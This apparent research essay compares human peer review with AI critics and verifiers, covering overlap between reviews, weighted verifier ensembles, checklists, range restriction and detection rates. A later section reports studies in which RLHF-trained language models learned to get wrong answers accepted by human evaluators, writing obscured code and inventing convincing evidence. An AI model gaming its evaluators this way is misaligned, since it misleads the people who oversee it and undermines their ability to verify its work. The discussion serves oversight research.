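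When each criticism in one review was paired with each criticism in another, about 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% from two human reviewers. An AI review contained about four criticisms, so on average each had almost one match in another AI's review. A human review contained about nine, and each had roughly 0.3 matches in another human's. The instructions probably explain some of this difference, because each AI could make at most five criticisms and presumably chose the most important, while the human reviewers could also list minor points.

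A second human reviewer made 26% of the points a first human reviewer had made, and a single AI reviewer made 27%. Three AI reviewers together made 46% of them. They would have made 61% if their reviews had been independent and every point had been equally easy to notice. The shortfall could come from some points being harder to notice than others, from the correlated errors that other studies have found among models, or from both.

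An AI reviewer can find problems that a human panel misses. About 26% of the AI criticisms were not raised in any human review of the same paper, and scientists in related fields judged 82% of these to be correct. These AI-only criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than the ones humans had also made. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI left the variety of a panel's criticisms almost unchanged, but a panel made up only of AIs would lose much of that variety.

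### Combining verdicts

Using several critics also requires a rule for when they disagree. Suppose three independent critics each reject 29% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, together they reject 64% of the wrong answers but also 27% of the right ones. If rejection takes two objections, they reject only 3% of the right answers, but they also reject only 20% of the wrong ones. When most critics miss most errors, a majority vote accepts more wrong answers than a single critic would.

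A better method gives more weight to more accurate critics. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that does this with very few labeled answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in a set covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, and 33 critics scored them. Weaver then picked one answer per question.

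| How the system picked the answer | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| First answer written | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| A perfect critic | 91.9% |

The plain average hardly helped, and the critics' individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weaver discards the least useful critics and estimates the accuracy of the others from how often they agree with each other. To see how this is possible, take three critics with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% whose mistakes are independent and equally common on right and wrong answers. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

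0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the answers. The first and third agree on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Only one set of accuracies above 50% gives these three figures, so a developer can work out the accuracies without knowing which answers are right.

The best way to combine such critics is to weight each vote by ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the critic's accuracy. The weights here are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so the best critic outvotes the other two together. Weaver uses a more general version that allows different error rates for right and wrong answers. It needs labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how many of the author's answers are right.

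This method's weak point is its assumption that critics err independently. Two critics that share a misconception agree more often, so the method overrates both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding critics improved on the best single one by up to 8.5%, but each new critic contributed less. They attribute the smaller gains to shared biases on hard questions.

Weaver's critics are weak only in that they are imperfect. The largest had 72 billion parameters, slightly more than the author. In a smaller version, an 8-billion-parameter author with critics no larger than itself reached 70%, compared with 57% for choosing the most common answer. Neither test shows that a group of critics can reliably judge a much stronger author.

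But a small critic can learn from a group of larger ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's performance. They trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Specialist reviewers and checklists

Medical journals have tried to improve reviewing by giving one reviewer a narrower job. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) tested this at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish journal that normally sends a paper to two clinical experts. They randomly chose some papers to go to a statistician as well. Independently of this, they chose some papers whose clinical reviewers would receive a letter enclosing one reporting checklist and suggesting others.

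Two raters who did not know which treatment each paper had received scored 115 papers before and after review, on a scale from 36 to 180. Adding a statistician raised the improvement by 5.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7), roughly doubling it. Suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance.

The statistician was also a third reviewer, so extra attention alone might explain the benefit. But some of the largest improvements were in the description of quantitative methods and study design, where one would expect a statistician to help. Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one and estimated the benefit of a statistical reviewer at 0.58 standard deviations. Both trials took place at *Medicina Clínica*, so the effect might differ at other journals.

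A checklist seems to help more when a specialist works through it. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011), the same journal randomly assigned 92 papers to receive the usual reviews alone or with an additional one by a senior statistician. The statistician compared each paper with the relevant reporting guideline and listed what was missing, making about 13 requests per paper.

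Of the papers with the additional review, 43% improved in overall quality, compared with 20% of the others. However, the difference in the main outcome, the average quality score, was only 0.25 on a five-point scale, and its confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.54) includes zero. The estimated benefit was similar whether or not one of the usual reviewers was a statistician, which suggests that checking item by item adds something beyond general statistical expertise.

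Authors were less willing to follow these requests than requests from the usual reviewers. Some were hard to meet once a study was over, such as requests for the reason behind a particular sample size. A critic can therefore find a real flaw without improving the paper.

The checker doesn't have to be senior. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a doctoral student who had worked on reporting guidelines for two years checked eight CONSORT items in trial reports submitted to *BMJ Open*. After revision, these papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for papers that received ordinary reviews. The trial included only 24 papers, and the researchers had to assume final scores for the six that the journal rejected. Each check took almost an hour and a half.

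Reminding ordinary reviewers takes much less effort but doesn't seem to work. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of the ten most important items that papers often report badly, and asked them to check each one. In the first, with 243 published reports of clinical trials, the papers whose reviewers got the email covered 69.3% of the items adequately, against 66.6% for the rest. In the second, with 178 published plans for clinical trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

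Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may be unwilling to take on another task and may know the guidelines no better than the authors do. Some reviewers may also have missed the email, or the authors may have ignored the reviewers' comments. By contrast, the novices who found so many omissions with the COBPeer tool had to answer every question.

A specific question can direct reviewers' attention to part of a paper, such as its statistics, but they may still lack the skill to judge it. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals in which reviewers of 107 papers answered a fixed set of questions. They agreed most often (72%) about a paper's flow and structure, and least often (52%) about whether its statistics were appropriate and well described.

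### Instructions for AI critics

AI critics are more likely than busy reviewers to act on a list of instructions, so a checklist might help them more. For example, a list of error types helped Gemini 3.1 Pro find many more mathematical errors in research papers. But instructions that require a skill the critic lacks can make it less accurate.

Elasky and colleagues' original instructions told the judge to work through an example itself, to treat the author's defense as biased, to reject an answer only if it could name an input on which the program fails, and to accept the answer when in doubt. Removing all four instructions raised the scores of the weaker judge, Qwen3.5-35B, by about eight points when there was no critic:

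| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B, original instructions | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B, original instructions | Qwen3.5-122B, simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66 | 75 | 80 | 79 |
| Answer and author's defense | 69 | 77 | 81 | 82 |
| Answer and one critique | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |

In some transcripts, the weaker judge invented a test case, made an arithmetic mistake while working through it, and so rejected a correct program. Changing the instructions had little effect on the stronger judge, or on either judge when it had a critique to read. A weak judge may be able to check someone else's specific objection but not come up with a sound test of its own. The experiment removed all four instructions together, so it can't show which of them did the harm.

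## How far do the peer-review results carry over to AI critics?

People and AI models both overlook many errors and find more when they have to check specific points, so the peer-review experiments are a good guide to AI critics in that respect. They are of little use for judging how much a critic's competence matters, because journal reviewers probably differ far less in ability than the models in AI experiments do. They also don't reproduce the conditions of AI feedback, where the flaws come from the author's own limitations and the author learns during training what the critic accepts.

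### A narrow range of ability

A journal reviewer's rank and experience hardly predict the quality of a review, whereas stronger AI models usually find more errors than weaker ones. Both results can be true because a correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow range of the population, an effect called range restriction. Journals choose reviewers who are already qualified, and some stop inviting those who do badly, while AI researchers compare models that range from barely competent to the best available.

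Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard formula for correcting a correlation for this effect. Rearranged, it predicts how far a correlation will shrink:

*r* = *ρ* / √(*ρ*² + *k*²(1 − *ρ*²))

Here *ρ* is the correlation in the whole population, *r* is the correlation in the selected group, and *k* is how many times wider the spread of ability is in the population than in the group.

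Suppose ability and the number of errors found have a correlation of 0.9 in the whole population. Ability then accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in errors found, and everything else (luck, effort, the topic of the paper) accounts for the other 19%. In a group whose spread of ability is a fifth as wide, the variation due to ability falls to a twenty-fifth, from 81 units to 3.24, while the other 19 units remain. Ability now accounts for 3.24 of 22.24 units, or about 15%, and the correlation falls to the square root of that, 0.38.

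| Spread of ability in the group | Correlation if it is 0.9 in the population | Correlation if it is 0.5 in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the population | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Half as wide | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| A fifth as wide | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A tenth as wide | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A study of 200 reviewers would usually fail to detect a correlation of 0.11, so finding no link among reviewers does not show that competence is irrelevant. The formula assumes that the number of errors found rises linearly with ability and that other influences vary equally at every level of ability. The figure of one fifth is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured how narrow the range of ability among reviewers is.

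Chess ratings show how much a selected sample can mislead. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared two databases of about 120,000 players each. The international federation's database had for decades listed only very strong players, while the German one covered competitive players of all levels. In the international data, players seemed to start competent at around age 10 and then improve slowly. In the German data, they started as novices and improved much faster. Putting both sets of ratings on a common scale did not remove the difference.

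Among AI critics of similar general ability, small differences in ability also seem to predict performance poorly. When models looked for errors planted in research papers, the weakest did far worse than the best, but the order among frontier models was much less predictable. A study limited to frontier models might conclude that general ability hardly matters, as the studies of peer reviewers seem to.

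But range restriction can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* ranged from junior to senior doctors, and their seniority still predicted almost nothing about how well they reviewed. Seniority is probably a poor measure of skill at reviewing.

A reviewer's past reviews are a better measure. In a study in the medical journal JAMA, Callaham and colleagues (1998) compared editors' ratings of 124 reviewers with the number of flaws each reported in an invented manuscript. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. So competence does matter among human reviewers, even in a selected group. If skill varied twice as much among everyone a journal could ask, the formula would put the correlation at about 0.78.

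An older study by Evans and colleagues also supports this. Callaham and Tercier report that a reviewer in that study had an 87% chance of writing a good review if they were under 40, worked at a top institution, knew the editor personally and did not know who the authors were, compared with 7% if they had none of these characteristics. Editors may get to know reviewers partly because they review well, so knowing the editor could be another sign of past performance.

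In the JAMA study, how often reviewers agreed with the editor's final decision was a poor predictor of how many flaws they could find. An AI critic that does well on a benchmark for predicting acceptance decisions may therefore still be bad at finding errors.

### Errors nobody looked for

To report an error, a reviewer has to examine the right part of the paper, recognize the error and decide to mention it. The detection rate is the product of the three:

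detection rate = (share examined) × (share recognized once examined) × (share reported once recognized)

You can't tell from an error count alone whether a reviewer failed to examine the places with errors or examined them and didn't recognize the errors. Suppose two reviewers report everything they recognize, and each finds 30% of the errors. One examines 40% of the places that contain errors and recognizes 75% of the errors there. The other examines everything and recognizes 30%. More time could double the first reviewer's score but might not help the second, who lacks the necessary knowledge.

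Radiologists have separated these kinds of miss by tracking eye movements. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment by Kundel and Nodine in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the radiologist never looked directly at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 0.6 seconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognize it. In the remaining 45%, they looked at it for longer but still did not report it.

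Finding one abnormality also makes people more likely to miss the next. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that in most such cases in radiology, the person had looked at the second abnormality without identifying it, rather than stopping the search before reaching it. In one study this was true of about 90% of the missed abnormalities. The time cutoffs used to classify the misses are rough, and reviewing a paper differs from reading an X-ray. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that reviewers would find most of the errors they miss if they simply kept reading.

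Studies of review time weakly support that doubt. Bruce and colleagues report that trained reviewers in the BMJ trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, while untrained reviewers spent 109. The trained reviewers found about one more error on the second paper, which the extra eight minutes can hardly explain. Schroter and colleagues found that all three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, but their error counts did not fall.

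Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Black and colleagues found that the time reviewers reported spending did not predict the quality of their reviews. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide to reviewing for librarians, cites one study in which reviews that took four hours or more were better and another in which quality stopped improving after three hours. None of these studies assigned reviewers different amounts of time. Reviewers who struggle with a paper may take longer over it, which would hide any benefit of extra time. The studies also usually measured quality by an editor's rating, not a count of errors.

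Some reviewers deliberately stop listing errors once they have reported a few fatal ones. Trisha Greenhalgh, who sent the BMJ three fatal flaws and offered to write more, argued in a letter to Times Higher Education that many other reviewers would have done the same. She also accused the journal of treating review as a technical task of spotting errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgment. Planted-error tests of AI critics have the same limitation, because a model can do well on them and still be near chance at judging which research is worth doing, as frontier models were in 2026.

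For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of review time is how long it reasons before giving a verdict. Researchers can set this directly, so they can test its effect in an experiment, which is missing for human reviewers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experts about research proposals more often when it reasoned for longer. Having a model check a paper passage by passage also helped it find more errors, which suggests that models, like people, miss many errors because they don't look for them. But effort is not the only limit, since critics that reasoned at length still missed more of a stronger author's errors than of a weaker author's.

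This also complicates comparisons between models. If a strong critic reasons for longer than a weak one, part of its advantage comes from effort. A fairer test would measure each critic at several reasoning lengths. If both stop improving with longer reasoning and the stronger one is still ahead, the remaining difference is more likely due to competence.

### Flaws that come from the author's limits

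In a planted-error experiment, the experimenters choose where to put the errors, regardless of what the paper's authors found difficult. An AI author's own mistakes cluster where its knowledge or reasoning is weak, and a similar critic is likely to be weak in the same places.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a critic catches 80% of the errors in most topics but only 20% in a few that it understands poorly. If an experimenter puts 10% of the planted errors in those few topics, the critic catches

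0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

of them. Now suppose the author is a similar model, and 70% of its own errors fall in those topics. The same critic catches

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

The critic's detection rate has roughly halved, even though the critic hasn't changed. An author with different weaknesses might return the rate to 74% or more.

Human authors' natural mistakes, like an AI's, come from what they don't know, and reviewers trained in the same field may have learned the same bad habits. The important difference is between planted and natural errors, and it affects both human and AI critics. Planted-error tests of AI models are therefore reasonably comparable with the BMJ's, but neither kind of test is a good guide to how many of an AI author's own mistakes a critic will catch.

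### Authors that learn what people accept

In the peer-review experiments, each paper was final before anyone reviewed it, so its author had no chance to learn what the reviewers liked. A real researcher may learn this over a career, but an AI author in training gets thousands of chances to learn what its critic likes.

The best-known experiment on this question with human critics comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences supply the reward. The experiment trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One model answered questions about long texts by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

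Having people score the answers during training would have cost too much, so both tasks used a substitute. For the reading questions, the reward came from a model trained to predict human judgments. One version of the model learned from judgments about this task, and another from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

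Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The 35 who judged answers to reading questions had three minutes for each, and the ten student programmers who judged code had ten minutes and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
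|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments about this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so almost all the extra approval was undeserved. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In programming, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 70% to 52%, a loss of about a quarter. The AI judges in Wang's planned comparisons lost more, but they supplied the reward themselves, whereas Wen's evaluators were fooled by tactics that a model had learned by training against a substitute for them.

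Evaluators used the full three minutes for the reading answers both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong reading answers contained more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less.

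Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified the faulty programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their trained model, whose flaws arose in training.

### What a later check found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with this experiment. The training program had cut the texts so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the reading questions were impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the texts at all. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

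Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model that saw the full texts and reasoned before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and judge exploitation disappeared. When they cut the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but it may not be the only reason for the original exploitation.

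Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems had also been cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. An online version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says that cutting problems short is common in practice, and that it withheld the texts from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

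The programming result is therefore the better evidence that training can make people accept more wrong work, while the reading results mostly show what happens when the judge lacks the information it needs. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' reactions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the amount of misleading language. *RLHS* (2025) traces part of the problem to evaluators rating advice before they know how it turns out, and reports better results when the feedback accounts for simulated consequences.

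None of these experiments measures the effect of a capability gap. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, and the author models they used were small and often failed at the task. None of the experiments trained author models of different strengths against the same human critics.

### Matches and mismatches

| Finding | Human reviewers | AI critics | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
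| Specific questions help critics find more | Yes, when they have to answer them | Often, if the critic has the skill | Match |
| Extra reviewers repeat the same points | Yes | Yes, and more often | Match |
| Training the author for approval makes critics accept more wrong work | Yes in programming, disputed for reading | Yes, in several experiments | Tentative match |
| More competent critics find more errors | Credentials hardly predict it, past ratings do | Yes across a wide range, less clearly among frontier models | Apparent conflict, partly due to range restriction |
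| Critics favor work close to their own | One study found higher scores, another lower | Judges score similar models higher | Partial conflict |
| Critics miss more of a stronger author's errors | Not tested | Yes | No human counterpart |
| Critics stop once they have found enough to reject | Some do | Not tested | No AI counterpart |
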